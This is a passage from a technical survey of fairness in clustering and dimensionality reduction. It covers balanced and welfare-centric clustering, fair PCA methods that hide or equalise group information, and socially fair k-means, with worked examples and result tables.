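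The burden can also fall on one group alone. If the town sends all four pupils to the school at 0, total travel is still 20 km, but the blue pupils do all of it; if it sends them all to the other school, the red pupils do. The k-median objective has the same value for both plans as for one that shares the travel between the groups. Researchers usually report the price of fairness for everyone together, which hides the difference. A rule requiring equal average distances for the groups would rule out both plans, but it doesn't constrain who shares a cluster with whom.

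A theorem in the critique shows that applying one rule everywhere can be worse than mixing groups only in some regions. Each person's utility is $3r$ minus the distance to their centre, plus $3r$ times the balance of their cluster, where $r$ is a unit of distance. Both regions have the same number of people from each group. Mixed clusters require people to travel at least $7r$ instead of $r$ in region 1, but at most $2r$ in region 2.

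| | Utility in region 1 | Utility in region 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix everywhere | At most $-r$ | At most $5r$ | At most $2r$ |
| Never mix | At most $2r$ | At most $2r$ | At most $2r$ |
| Mix only in region 2 | $2r$ | At least $4r$ | At least $3r$ |

The result depends on how much people value a mixed cluster. In region 1, mixing adds at least $6r$ to each journey, so it could be worthwhile only if people valued a perfectly mixed cluster at more than $6r$, twice the theorem's figure. But the general point holds for any choice of numbers, because a fixed bound doesn't depend on how far people have to travel to meet it.

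Three of the critique's four authors later turned it into an algorithm. Zhang, Esmaeili and Morgenstern (2025), in *Welfare-Centric Clustering*, define the loss of group $h$, which has $n_h$ members, as

$$D_h = \frac{\lambda\, \mathcal{D}_h + (1-\lambda)\, \mathcal{V}_h}{n_h}$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_h$ is the group's total distance to its centres, and $\mathcal{V}_h$ is the sum over clusters of the cluster's size times the amount by which the group's share falls outside its permitted range. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much distance matters. The algorithm minimises either the loss of the worse-off group or the sum of the losses, up to a constant factor and a small added term. On three datasets with $\lambda = 0.5$, the version for the worse-off group beat all competing methods, and the version for the sum roughly tied with the best of them. The evidence is modest because Zhang and colleagues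 judged every method by the objective that theirs was built to minimise.

Choosing $\lambda$ is hard because distances and shares have different units. For the four pupils with $\lambda = 0.5$ and no slack in the shares, separate schools give each group a loss of 0.5. Mixed schools with shared travel give each group a loss of 2.5 if distance is in kilometres, but 0.25 if it is in tens of kilometres. The best plan changes with the unit, so whoever sets $\lambda$ has to decide how many kilometres of travel to accept in exchange for a mixed school.

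### What happens after the clustering

Clustering is often the first step of an analysis, and later steps may assume that people in a cluster are alike. For example, analysts often flag points far from their cluster's centre as outliers. If a mixing rule has sent the two blue pupils 10 km to the school at 0, they look like outliers, and an anti-fraud system that used this method would investigate only blue people. Dickerson and colleagues suggest using an ordinary clustering to find outliers, but then the fair clustering no longer serves that purpose.

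Another common step is to train a separate simple classifier for each cluster. In one example, a straight line separates the two classes perfectly within each ordinary cluster. Mixing the groups puts red and blue points, which need different dividing lines, in the same cluster, and no single line fits both. Classifiers trained on the fair clusters therefore make more errors than those trained on the ordinary ones.

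Fairness can also be lost after clustering. Dickerson and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a sequence of fair algorithms need not be fair overall. An advertiser might start with perfectly mixed clusters but then show well-paid jobs only to the people in each cluster who are most likely to click on them, who might nearly all be men.

In some applications, mixing the groups is a mistake. Chierichetti and colleagues balanced the diabetes patients by gender, but Dickerson and colleagues object that medical differences between groups may be what a doctor needs to see. They also find the field's evidence weak. Most papers use public datasets, some about two decades old, without showing that they are suited to clustering, and hardly any start from a documented case of harm. Most methods also need to know everyone's group, and few researchers have considered that people might give a false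 address to get a better school.

### When a mixed cluster helps anyone

Balance makes most sense when nobody yet knows what will happen to each cluster. Suppose a company divides 1,000 users, 400 of them women, into two market segments of 500. If each segment is 40% women, a recruiter can advertise well-paid jobs to either one, and 40% of the people who see the advertisements will be women. If women's share of each segment can vary between 32% and 50%, their share of the audience will also fall within that range. Zhang and colleagues justify the mixing rule this way, arguing that any outcome that depends only on the cluster reaches the groups in proportion.

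This guarantee doesn't require anyone to predict outcomes or measure welfare, but it holds only as long as later decisions depend on the cluster alone. Mixing groups in proportion also makes customer segments less useful, because companies form them to bring similar customers together.

A company that controls the advertisements itself can balance the audience without changing the clusters. If the natural segments are 70% and 10% women, it can show the well-paid jobs equally often in both, and women will still be 40% of the audience. The case for balanced clusters is therefore strongest when the people who make the clusters can't control how others use them.

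In school assignment, a mixed cluster can directly benefit pupils if they learn from classmates unlike themselves. Bercea and colleagues use the example of giving each school equal numbers of boys and girls. This should add little travel, since boys and girls live in the same streets. Mixing by race or income may require long journeys, especially in segregated cities, where people have most reason to want such mixing. Bercea and colleagues also warn that an official who wants a school for boys can make it look balanced by assigning it girls who are unlikely to attend.

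Mixing can harm a group that benefits only above a certain share of a cluster. Lawless and Günlük (2024), in *Fair Minimum Representation Clustering via Integer Programming*, give the example of voters divided into constituencies that each elect a representative. A minority with 30% of the votes, spread evenly, can be outvoted in every constituency. They propose instead that each group reach a threshold, such as half the members, in a minimum number of clusters.

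Ordinary clustering can leave a minority without a majority in any cluster. In census records of 48,842 people, about 85% of them white, white people dominated every cluster even when there were 20. Lawless and Günlük's rule requires a group to reach a minimum share of a set number of clusters, and their algorithm met these thresholds on standard datasets with almost no increase in the objective that clustering minimizes. For a 30% minority and ten constituencies, one version of the rule requires the minority to make up at least half the voters in six. A rule that kept the minority's share of every constituency between 24% and 37.5% would forbid all six.

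## Removing group membership from dimension-reduced data

When clusters mix the groups in proportion, it is hard to infer someone's group from their cluster. The same idea applies to dimensionality reduction, where a program compresses each person's record to a few numbers. Nobody should be able to infer the person's group from those numbers. This criterion applies independence to the data instead of to a decision. It is useful because an organisation can compress its data once, and any decision rule later built on the compressed version will also satisfy independence.

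### How well a classifier can guess the group

Olfat and Aswani (2018), in *Convex Formulations for Fair Principal Component Analysis*, define the requirement through someone who tries to guess. Let $\Pi(x)$ be the compressed record of person $x$, and let $h$ be a classifier that guesses from it whether the person is blue or green. The compression is $\Delta$-fair for a family of classifiers if every $h$ in the family satisfies

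$$\big|P(h(\Pi(x))=\text{blue} \mid G=\text{blue}) - P(h(\Pi(x))=\text{blue} \mid G=\text{green})\big| \le \Delta$$

A $\Delta$ of 0 means that no classifier in the family does better than chance at guessing group membership. $\Delta$ also limits how differently a classifier can treat the two groups, because any decision can be read as a guess about group membership. The invented bank lends to 50% of blue applicants and 25% of green ones, so someone who took each approval as a guess of "blue" would get a gap of 0.25. If $\Delta$ is 0.1, no classifier in the family can approve the two groups at rates more than 10 percentage points apart, whatever it is meant to predict.

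Ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions with the most variance. Olfat and Aswani also require the compressed groups to have nearly equal averages and covariances (the covariance describes how widely the numbers spread and how they vary together). If $P$ is the matrix that projects the data $X$ onto the chosen directions and $f$ is the difference between the group averages, they solve

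$$\max_{P,\,t}\; \langle X^\top X, P\rangle - \mu t \quad \text{subject to} \quad \operatorname{trace}(P)\le d,\;\; 0 \preceq P \preceq I,\;\; \langle P, ff^\top\rangle \le \delta^2$$

where further constraints force $t$ to grow with the difference between the covariances. The limit on the trace replaces the requirement of exactly $d$ directions, which would make the problem non-convex. The program then keeps the $d$ directions with the most weight in the solution.

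On census records reduced to five directions, the best linear classifier's gap fell from 0.54 under ordinary PCA to 0.14 with equal averages and 0.07 with both constraints. A more flexible classifier still reached a gap of 0.35 with equal averages and 0.15 with both constraints. The compressed data kept 11% of the original variance under ordinary PCA and 5% with both constraints.

Their main example concerns health insurers, who might set prices by customers' physical activity. Olfat and Aswani took a week of motion-sensor data from about 6,000 American women, compressed each woman's average day to five numbers and ran k-means with three clusters. About 36% of the women were over 40. The table shows their share of each cluster:

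| | Ordinary PCA | Equal averages | Equal averages and covariances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 | 43% | 34% | 36% |
| Cluster 2 | 33% | 39% | 36% |
| Cluster 3 | 9% | 33% | 37% |

The ordinary clusters differed mostly in activity after 3 p.m., and the fairer ones differed during working hours. An insurer that priced by the ordinary clusters would largely be pricing one of them by age. But an insurer would want clusters that predict medical costs, and the experiment measured only the age mix, not whether the new clusters still predict those costs. The method stops activity from standing in for age, but an insurer usually knows its customers' ages and could still use them directly.

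### Removing the direction between the group averages

Kleindessner, Russell and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient fair PCA for fair representation learning*, found a much simpler method. Ideally they would defeat every possible guesser, but a linear projection can't always do that. They ask instead that every linear score computed from the compressed data have zero covariance with group membership. Let $X$ now have one column per person, and let $\mathbf{z}$ hold each person's group (1 or 0) minus the average of those values. They solve

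$$\max_{U^\top U=I} \operatorname{trace}(U^\top XX^\top U) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbf{z}^\top X^\top U = 0$$

The vector $X\mathbf{z}$ points from one group's average to the other's, so the constraint allows only directions perpendicular to it. The algorithm removes the direction of $X\mathbf{z}$ from the data and runs ordinary PCA on what remains.

Suppose a bank has the income and savings of eight applicants, measured from the average. The blue applicants' incomes are 3 or 1, the green applicants' are −1 or −3, and savings are 1 or −1 in both groups. Each group has one applicant with each combination. Then

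$$XX^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 40 & 0 \\ 0 & 8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad X\mathbf{z} = \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix} 8 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} - \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix} -8 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 8 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

If the bank wants one number per applicant, ordinary PCA keeps income, because 40 is more than 8, and the sign of the income reveals the group. The fair version requires a direction $u$ with $8u_1 = 0$, so it keeps savings. Half of each group has savings of 1 and half has −1, so nobody can infer the group from savings. The reconstruction error rises from 8 to 40.

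Making the averages equal hides group membership completely here because the groups differ only in their averages. Kleindessner and colleagues prove that the same holds, in large samples, if both groups follow normal distributions with the same covariance.

### Equal averages, different spreads

They also give an example in which the method fails. In it, 100 blue people are at the centre of a circle and 100 green people are spaced evenly around it. The two groups' averages already coincide, so the constraint changes nothing. Any projection onto a line puts all the blue people and at most two green people at zero, so the rule "anyone who isn't at zero is green" is right for at least 198 of the 200 people. Even a single cutoff just above zero is right for about 75%, so zero covariance doesn't fully protect against linear classifiers either.

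A variant of the method is also meant to equalise covariances, by first keeping the directions in which the groups' spreads differ least. This can't work in this example, because the green people are more spread out in every direction. Even equal covariances may not hide group membership. Suppose the compressed number is −1 or 1, equally often, for blue people. For green people it is 0 three quarters of the time and −2 or 2 an eighth of the time each. Both groups have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, but anyone who sees a person's number can tell which group they belong to.

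### Matching whole distributions

The stronger demand is that the compressed data have the same distribution in both groups. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and Efficient MMD-based Fair PCA via Optimization over Stiefel Manifold*, measure departures from this with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It starts from a similarity between two people, usually $k(x,y)=e^{-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}$, which is 1 for identical records and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If $X$ and $X'$ are random people from one group, and $Y$ and $Y'$ from the other, then

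$$\text{MMD}^2 = E[k(X,X')] + E[k(Y,Y')] - 2E[k(X,Y)]$$

If people are as similar across groups as within them, the terms cancel. Suppose all blue people are at 0, half the green people are at −1 and half at 1, and $\sigma=1$. The average similarity is 1 among blue people, 0.57 among green people and 0.61 across groups, so the squared MMD is about 0.35, although both groups have an average position of 0. With this similarity measure, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

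Lee and colleagues look for the directions that keep the most variance while making the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the compressed groups zero. Their algorithm adds a penalty for MMD and raises the penalty until the MMD falls below a chosen tolerance, though it may find only a local optimum. In one test, the two groups had the same averages and covariances, but one formed a single cloud and the other formed two separate clusters. Ordinary PCA and Olfat and Aswani's method both left the clusters visible, while the MMD method blended the groups.

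Kleindessner and colleagues compared these methods by compressing census records from 97 features to ten, then training classifiers to predict who earned over $50,000. "Gap" is the difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions.

| Method | Variance kept | Squared MMD | Linear classifier: accuracy, gap | Non-linear classifier: accuracy, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PCA | 21.8% | 0.195 | 82.7%, 0.18 | 93.6%, 0.16 |
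| Equal averages | 19.6% | 0.014 | 81.3%, 0.04 | 93.4%, 0.16 |
| Equal averages, similar covariances | 12.8% | 0.004 | 75.1%, 0.00 | 86.9%, 0.09 |
| MMD, loose tolerance | 18.9% | 0.005 | 80.5%, 0.03 | 93.1%, 0.15 |
| MMD, strict tolerance | 12.4% | 0.002 | 75.1%, 0.00 | 83.6%, 0.05 |

Making the group averages equal cut the linear classifier's gap by more than three quarters and lowered its accuracy by 1.4 points, but it had no effect on the non-linear classifier's gap. The two gaps of zero are meaningless, because a classifier that always predicts no also has an accuracy of 75.1%.

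A small MMD did not guarantee a small gap either. With the loose tolerance, squared MMD fell by 97% but the non-linear gap barely changed. A classifier that predicts incomes almost perfectly has to reproduce most of any income gap between the groups. However, the non-linear accuracies may be inflated. In Lee and colleagues' version of the experiment, the same kind of classifier was 99.93% accurate on German credit data, which suggests that it had memorised individuals.

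The clearest advantage of the simpler method is speed. With 100 features, Olfat and Aswani's program took over 2,000 seconds and the MMD method took 1.3 seconds. Even with 800 features, Kleindessner and colleagues' algorithms took less than half a second, while the MMD method took 43 seconds.

*Fair CCA for Fair Representation Learning* (2025) applies the idea to canonical correlation analysis, which finds patterns shared by two sets of measurements. *Incorporating Fairness Constraints into Archetypal Analysis* (2025) applies it to archetypal analysis, which describes each person as a blend of extreme profiles. This method, too, protects only against linear models that try to predict group membership.

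### The Pokémon Theorem

Equal averages and equal covariances are each a finite list of criteria, where a criterion requires some function of a person's data to have the same average in both groups. Smola and Smola prove that no finite list is enough, a result they call the Pokémon Theorem because you can't catch them all. If the groups' data have different distributions, some criterion fails no matter how many others hold.

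The proof uses a similarity measure like the one above to represent the difference between the two distributions as a vector whose length is the MMD. Each criterion becomes a direction, and it holds if the vector has no component in that direction. If every criterion on the list holds but the groups differ, the vector is nonzero and at right angles to all of their directions, so the criterion given by the vector's own direction fails.

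The theorem requires a similarity measure that can distinguish any two distributions, which the one above can. If the data can take infinitely many values, then for every finite list of criteria there are groups that satisfy all of them but still have different distributions. If the data take only $d$ values, $d-1$ well-chosen criteria are enough to guarantee that the distributions match. If only linear rules on $d$ features are a concern, it is enough for the groups to have equal averages of those features.

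Smola and Smola also matched groups exactly on the average of every feature, in two sets of income records and the COMPAS data. An MMD test still detected a difference between the groups in all three datasets.

In this theorem, "fair" means that the groups' data are identically distributed, which is more than most people would ask for. Smola and Smola accept that whether a remaining difference matters depends on the application. In their experiments, the best 2 to 30 criteria, depending on the dataset, removed 90% of the squared MMD. So although the theorem is a good reason to distrust certificates of fairness, it does little to justify giving up on checklists.

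The paper's second result extends the conflict between independence and separation from scores to compressed data. If base rates differ, features that satisfy both are useless for prediction. The theorem needs both conditions, although the abstract reads as if hiding the group were enough to destroy all predictive signal. Suppose the invented bank, where 50 of 100 blue and 35 of 100 green applicants would repay, keeps only a tag that marks 35 future repayers in each group. The tag is independent of group and highly predictive, but it violates separation because it marks 70% of blue repayers and all the green ones.

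If a tag also satisfies separation, it has the same true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) in both groups. It then marks a share $\text{FPR} + p(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})$ of a group with base rate $p$. At base rates of 50% and 35%, these shares are equal only if TPR equals FPR, which makes the tag no better than random guessing.

Approximate fairness leaves more room. For a yes-or-no decision, let $\varepsilon$ be the gap in approval rates and $\rho$ the larger of the gaps in TPR and FPR. In each group,

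$$|\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}| \le \frac{\varepsilon+\rho}{|p_a-p_b|}$$

The bank's base rates differ by 15 percentage points. A perfect predictor has equal error rates and a 15-point gap in approvals, so it meets the bound exactly. If the bank replaces its prediction with a fixed answer for a random 60% of applicants, the signal falls to 0.4 and the gap to 6 points, which also meets the bound exactly. Smola and Smola tested existing methods for learning fair features, and most kept much less signal than the bound allows.

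### What hiding a group costs its members

The most serious objection to hiding group membership is that doing so can also remove information the group's members may need. In the example with eight applicants, the fair compression discards income entirely, including the difference between green applicants at −1 and those at −3. If income predicts repayment, the bank can no longer identify the safer green borrowers. Subtracting each group's average income would keep that difference, but the bank would then have to know every applicant's group. *Understanding Fairness and Prediction Error through Subspace Decomposition and Influence Analysis* (2025) similarly criticises an earlier projection method for concentrating on removing group information without explicitly preserving what predicts the outcome.

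In *TEMPER*, Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) tried to remove gender from the lists of numbers that face recognition systems store for each face. Linear methods failed. With LEACE, which provably defeats linear classifiers, the strongest attacker still identified gender correctly more than 70% of the time at every setting. Their own method, which they trained against a non-linear classifier, brought attackers close to chance, but the share of genuine matches that the system recognised fell from 97.6% to 82.4%, at a false match rate of one in 1,000. Some loss is unavoidable, because numbers that identify a person exactly also determine that person's gender.

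All of these fair PCA methods also need to know people's groups, at least in the data from which they learn the directions. *Identifying Representational Biases in Datasets Using PCA* (2026) discusses a related method that evens out reconstruction quality, and points out that the law may forbid collecting such data. Olfat and Aswani warn that data can meet the constraints for gender and for race separately and still single out women of one race, unless the constraints also cover the combination.

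Kleindessner and colleagues offer a milder version that equalises averages only among people with a positive outcome, such as those who would repay. It is meant to provide equal opportunity without forcing groups with different base rates to look alike. But whoever compresses the data must then know what it will be used to predict, which removes much of the appeal of compressing it once for every purpose. Smola and Smola leave open which features would best serve a whole family of tasks.

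## Groups represented equally well in clustering and dimensionality reduction

A bank that hides group membership in its data may also discard details it needs to tell applicants in the same group apart. Some researchers have almost the opposite goal and want a summary of the data to keep as much information about each group as about the others. If the summary is a set of cluster centres, members of each group should be about as close to a centre as members of the other groups. If it is a compressed version of each record, a program should be able to reconstruct the original records about equally well for every group.

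Clusters can contain the right mix of groups and still represent one group worse than another. Abbasi, Bhaskara and Venkatasubramanian (2020) illustrate this in *Fair Clustering via Equitable Group Representations* with clusters that have the required proportions of red and blue points. Red points are the majority, so the centres end up among them and further from the blue points. The paper's practical example is polling stations, and it cites a study of the 2016 US election in which voters in mostly Black neighbourhoods waited 29% longer than voters in white ones. Those voters care about the distance to the station and the queue there, which a rule about the mix of voters at each station doesn't address.

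### The larger of two average costs

Ghadiri, Samadi and Vempala (2020), in *Socially Fair k-Means Clustering*, independently proposed nearly the same objective. For groups $A$ and $B$, the algorithm chooses the set of centres $C$ that minimises the larger of the groups' average costs:

$$\min_C \max\left\{\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{p\in A} d(p,C)^2,\;\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{p\in B} d(p,C)^2\right\}$$

Here $d(p,C)$ is the distance from person $p$ to the nearest centre. Abbasi and colleagues allow any number of groups and also use unsquared distances, as in k-median.

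Suppose 80 blue voters live at kilometre 0 of a road and 20 green voters live at kilometre 10, and the town can open one polling station. Ordinary k-means puts it at the average position, kilometre 2, so the average squared distance is 4 for blue voters and 64 for green voters. The fair objective puts it at kilometre 5, where both averages are 25. The average over all voters rises from 16 to 25, and the ratio of the two, called the price of fairness, is about 1.6.

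Abbasi and colleagues minimise the larger cost instead of requiring equal costs, because a town could make costs equal with a station that is equally bad for everybody.

On US census records, Ghadiri and colleagues found that ordinary k-means clustering left women up to 15% further from their cluster centres than men, measured by average squared distance. The average for Asian and Pacific Islander people was up to four times that for white people. These gaps could mean that the algorithm fits some groups worse than it could, or only that those groups' records vary more, so that no set of centres would fit them as well as the others.

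### A fair version of Lloyd's algorithm

Lloyd's algorithm, the usual method for k-means, starts with random centres and repeats two steps. It assigns every point to the nearest centre, then moves each centre to the average of its points. Fair-Lloyd, by Ghadiri and colleagues, changes only the second step. It keeps the current clusters and moves the centres to minimise the larger of the two groups' average squared distances from point to centre.

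With two groups, these positions are easy to find. Within a cluster, a group's total squared distance to the centre is the sum of its total squared distance to the group's own mean, which doesn't depend on the centre, and the number of members times the squared distance from that mean to the centre. Any centre off the straight line between the two groups' means can be moved onto it, closer to both means, so the best centre must be on that line.

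In cluster $i$, let $l_i$ be the distance between the two means, $\alpha_i$ the fraction of all of group $A$ in the cluster, and $\beta_i$ the fraction of group $B$. The best centre divides the line between the means in the ratio

$$x_i : (l_i - x_i) \;=\; (1-\gamma)\,\beta_i : \gamma\,\alpha_i$$

where $x_i$ is its distance from $A$'s mean and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the same for every cluster. The algorithm therefore has to search for only one number. Raising $\gamma$ moves every centre towards $A$'s means, which lowers $A$'s cost and raises $B$'s, and the search stops when the two are equal. If one group has the higher cost even with every centre at its own means, the centres stay there.

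$\gamma$ acts as the weight on group $A$. Ordinary k-means sets it to $A$'s share of the population, which is 0.8 for the blue voters and gives $x = 2$. The fair solution sets it to 0.5. So for given clusters, the fair centres are those ordinary k-means would choose if each green voter counted four times.

On benchmark datasets, Fair-Lloyd gave the groups equal average squared distances to their nearest cluster centers and took only slightly longer than Lloyd's algorithm. Methods that keep the groups in proportion within each cluster did badly on this measure. Like Lloyd's algorithm, Fair-Lloyd can get stuck at a solution far from the best.

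A simple method from Abbasi and colleagues gives each person a weight of one divided by the size of their group, then runs an ordinary clustering algorithm on the weighted data. The objective is then the sum of the groups' averages, which is at most $m$ times the largest average, where $m$ is the number of groups. An algorithm with approximation factor $\alpha$ for ordinary clustering therefore has a factor of at most $\alpha m$ for the fair version.

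Improving on a factor of $m$ is difficult with the standard linear program, which allows partly open centres. Suppose ten people, each a group of their own, live 1 km from one another, and we can open nine centres. The program opens nine tenths of a centre at each home, so everyone travels 0.1 km on average. With whole centres, somebody has to travel 1 km, ten times as far. This example applies only to this linear program, and other algorithms may do better. Abbasi and colleagues get a constant factor from the same program by allowing slightly more than $k$ centres.

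### Unequal detail in compressed faces

Two years earlier, Samadi, Tantipongpipat and colleagues had found a similar problem in PCA in *The Price of Fair PCA* (2018). They compressed photographs of faces, each with 1,764 pixels, to a few numbers. The average reconstruction error was higher for women than for men, and at 20 numbers per face the gap was up to 10% of the total error. The gap remained when they drew samples of 1,000 faces in which men and women were equally likely, so it isn't explained by the collection having far more photographs of men.

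Compressing each group separately would avoid the conflict, but Samadi and colleagues reject this because using different models for different groups raises legal and ethical concerns. They instead look for one set of directions for all groups.

Fair clustering minimises the larger of the two groups' errors. Cases like the following are a reason not to do the same in dimensionality reduction. Group A has a variance of 4 both horizontally and vertically. Group B varies only horizontally, with a variance of 3. The program can keep only one direction.

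| Direction kept | A's error | B's error | Larger error | A's excess loss | B's excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Diagonal | 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Vertical | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 3 |

The larger error is 4 for every direction, so this criterion does not distinguish a direction that keeps everything about B from one that keeps nothing. Ordinary PCA would at least choose the horizontal direction.

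A tie-breaking rule would solve this exact case, but the problem also occurs without a tie. If A's vertical variance were 4.01, the larger error would be 4.01 for the horizontal direction and 4 for the vertical one. Minimising the larger error would then select the vertical direction, which would reduce A's error by 0.01 and raise B's by 3.

Samadi and colleagues therefore compare each group with the best that it could have had alone. If $AP$ is group $A$'s data after projection and $\hat A$ is the best approximation of $A$ with the same number of dimensions, the group's average excess loss is

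$$L_A(P) = \frac{1}{|A|}\Big(\lVert A - AP\rVert^2 - \lVert A - \hat A\rVert^2\Big)$$

Fair PCA minimises the larger of $L_A$ and $L_B$. In the table, A's excess loss is always zero because every direction is equally good for A, so fair PCA selects the horizontal direction.

With two groups, the best solution always gives them equal excess losses. Suppose instead that it gave group A a larger excess loss than group B. A would still have the larger loss after any small enough change to the projection, so if such a change reduced A's error, it would give a better solution. A's error must therefore be at a local minimum. Every local minimum of a group's reconstruction error is also a global minimum, where the excess loss is zero. B's excess loss would then be negative, which is impossible.

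Equalizing the losses can hurt one group more than it helps the other, though. Suppose there are equally many blue and green people, blue records vary only horizontally with a variance of 4, and green records vary only vertically with a variance of 1. Ordinary PCA keeps the horizontal direction, so blue people lose nothing and green people lose 1. Fair PCA tilts the direction by about 27 degrees so that each group loses 0.8, which reduces the green group's loss by 0.2 but increases the blue group's by 0.8.

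The losses are also equal only in absolute terms, since blue people lose 20% of their variance and green people lose 80%. To equalize the proportional losses instead, one could divide each group's loss by the variance it would have kept if the direction had been chosen for that group alone. The direction would then tilt to 45 degrees, and each group would lose half its variance. The method in *Multi-Criteria Dimensionality Reduction with Applications to Fairness* (Tantipongpipat, Samadi and colleagues, 2020) allows such weights.

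On the face images, Tantipongpipat and colleagues report that women's excess loss under ordinary PCA was 5 to 10 times men's, although the raw errors differed by only about 10%. Men make up most of the data and so largely determine the directions PCA chooses. Their excess loss was therefore small, which probably explains part of the ratio.

### Raw cost and excess loss in clustering

The same objection applies exactly to k-median when groups are compared by their raw average distances. Suppose half the blue voters live at kilometre 0 and half at kilometre 20, while half the green voters live at kilometre 14 and half at kilometre 16. Blue voters travel 10 km on average wherever the town puts a single polling station on this stretch. Green voters travel 1 km on average if the station is at kilometre 15 and 10 km if it is at kilometre 5. The larger group average is 10 km in both cases, so the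 fair objective rates the two locations equally. Minimising the larger excess loss instead puts the station between kilometres 14 and 16.

The objection is weaker for k-means, because moving the station towards the blue voters' average position always reduces their squared distances a little. If 80% of the voters are blue, the possible rules give these results:

| Rule | Station at km | Blue average cost | Green average cost |
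|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary k-means | 11.0 | 101.0 | 17.0 |
| Minimise the larger cost | 10.0 | 100.0 | 26.0 |
| Minimise the larger excess (difference) | 12.5 | 106.3 | 7.3 |
| Minimise the larger excess (ratio) | 14.5 | 120.7 | 1.2 |

Minimising the larger cost raises the green voters' cost by 9 to save the blue voters 1.

Abbasi and colleagues recognise the problem and offer as an alternative the ratio of a group's cost to the cost of the best clustering for that group alone. They don't pursue the difference between these two costs, which is closest to fair PCA, because finding a group's best clustering is NP-hard. An approximate value is enough for the ratio, since an estimate at most twice the true optimum changes the ratio by at most a factor of two. The same estimate can distort the difference much more. If a group's cost is 21 and its true optimum is 10, an estimate of 20 shrinks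 the difference from 11 to 1.

They also argue informally that equal average costs conflict with equal ratios of cost to optimum, much as calibration conflicts with equal error rates. If the average cost is above zero, two groups can be equal on both measures only if they have the same optimum.

The right measure depends on what the centres are for. A blue voter who has to travel 10 km is no better off because blue voters are scattered and would be hard to serve in any town, so raw distance seems the better measure for polling stations and clinics, with ties broken in favour of the other group. When the centres only summarise data, such as typical customers in a market study, a varied group will always have larger errors, so excess loss is the better way to tell whether the summary neglects it.

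### From one extra dimension to none

Fair PCA has no simple formula like ordinary PCA. Samadi and colleagues start with the same relaxation that Olfat and Aswani used for hiding groups, in which the program can keep a direction partially. Let $\Sigma_A$ be group $A$'s covariance matrix and $c_A$ the most variance that any $d$ directions can keep for it. They solve

$$\min_{P,\,z}\; z \quad \text{subject to} \quad z \ge c_A - \langle \Sigma_A, P\rangle,\quad z \ge c_B - \langle \Sigma_B, P\rangle,\quad \operatorname{trace}(P)\le d,\quad 0 \preceq P \preceq I$$

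The solution may spread small weights over many directions. A second program keeps those directions and re-optimizes their weights, which must lie between 0 and 1 and add up to at most $d$. With $n$ directions there are $n+1$ unknowns, the weights and $z$, so at least $n+1$ constraints must hold exactly at a corner of the set of allowed solutions. At most three of these are the two loss limits and the limit on the total, so at least $n-2$ weights are exactly 0 or 1. At most two weights are fractions, and if there are two, they add up to 1. The result therefore has at most $d+1$ dimensions, and it is at least as fair as the best solution with $d$. For example, reducing each face to 20 numbers may require a 21st. With $k$ groups, the same argument gives up to $k-1$ extra dimensions.

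Samadi and colleagues asked whether the extra dimensions were necessary. Tantipongpipat and colleagues proved that they aren't with two groups, because every corner solution of the first program has at most $d$ dimensions. An algorithm can therefore solve the two-group problem exactly in polynomial time.

Shen, Davis and colleagues (2025) address the next difficulty, speed, in *Hidden Convexity of Fair PCA and Fast Solver via Eigenvalue Optimization*. They plot each possible projection as a point whose coordinates are the two groups' losses. When the data have more than two features, these points form a convex region, and the fair solution is the lowest point where the region meets the diagonal. To find it, they give the groups weights of $t$ and $1-t$, run ordinary PCA on the weighted data, and search for the best $t$. As in Fair-Lloyd, the problem reduces to finding how much weight to give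 each group.

With 100 dimensions on the face images, their method took 7 seconds, compared with 57 for the 2018 method and 6 for ordinary PCA. It was at most 86% slower than ordinary PCA. Requiring full equality raised the total reconstruction error by between 0.01% and 20%, depending on the dataset and the number of dimensions.

With ordinary PCA, someone who has ten components and wants only five can drop the last five. This may not work with fair PCA, because the best fair solution with five dimensions may share no direction with the best one with ten. Matakos, Ciaperoni and Mannila (2025), in *Fair PCA, One Component at a Time*, choose directions one at a time so that later ones can be dropped. Each new direction minimises the largest gap, across groups, between the variance it keeps for a group and the most that any single direction could keep for that group. The algorithm then removes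 that direction from the data and repeats.

With two groups, the shortfalls are equal at every step. The excess losses against each group's best $d$ dimensions may differ, because once the earlier directions are fixed, every remaining direction may widen the gap between them. Users therefore have to choose between nested components and exactly equal excess losses. The nested version is faster: it found eight components in under three seconds on every dataset, while Tantipongpipat and colleagues' program took up to six minutes.

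### The effect of a small penalty

Xu, Yang and Wood (2026), in *Fairness-Regularized Principal Component Analysis*, study compromises between ordinary and fair PCA. If $R(P)$ is the average reconstruction error and $B(P)$ the largest excess loss of any group, they minimise

$$R(P) + \lambda B(P)$$

They prove that, under a mild condition, a small penalty $\lambda$ lowers the largest excess loss by about $2\zeta\lambda$ and raises the average error by about $\zeta\lambda^2$, where $\zeta$ depends on the data. Halving the penalty therefore roughly halves the gain in fairness but cuts the increase in error to about a quarter.

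Suppose two groups of equal size have these covariance matrices:

$$\Sigma_{\text{blue}} = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_{\text{green}} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

Their average has 4 and 2 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so ordinary PCA keeps the horizontal direction. Green people would do best with the diagonal direction, and the horizontal one gives them an excess loss of 1. If the program turns the direction by an angle $t$ (in radians), the average error becomes $2 + 2\sin^2 t$ and the green loss becomes $1 - \sin 2t$. A turn of 0.05, or about 3 degrees, lowers the green loss by 10% and raises the average error by only 0.25%. The average error barely changes because it starts at its minimum, where it is flat, while the green group's error starts above its minimum and falls at once. Making the two groups' losses equal takes a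 turn of nearly 10 degrees, which lowers the green loss by a third and raises the average error by 2.7%.

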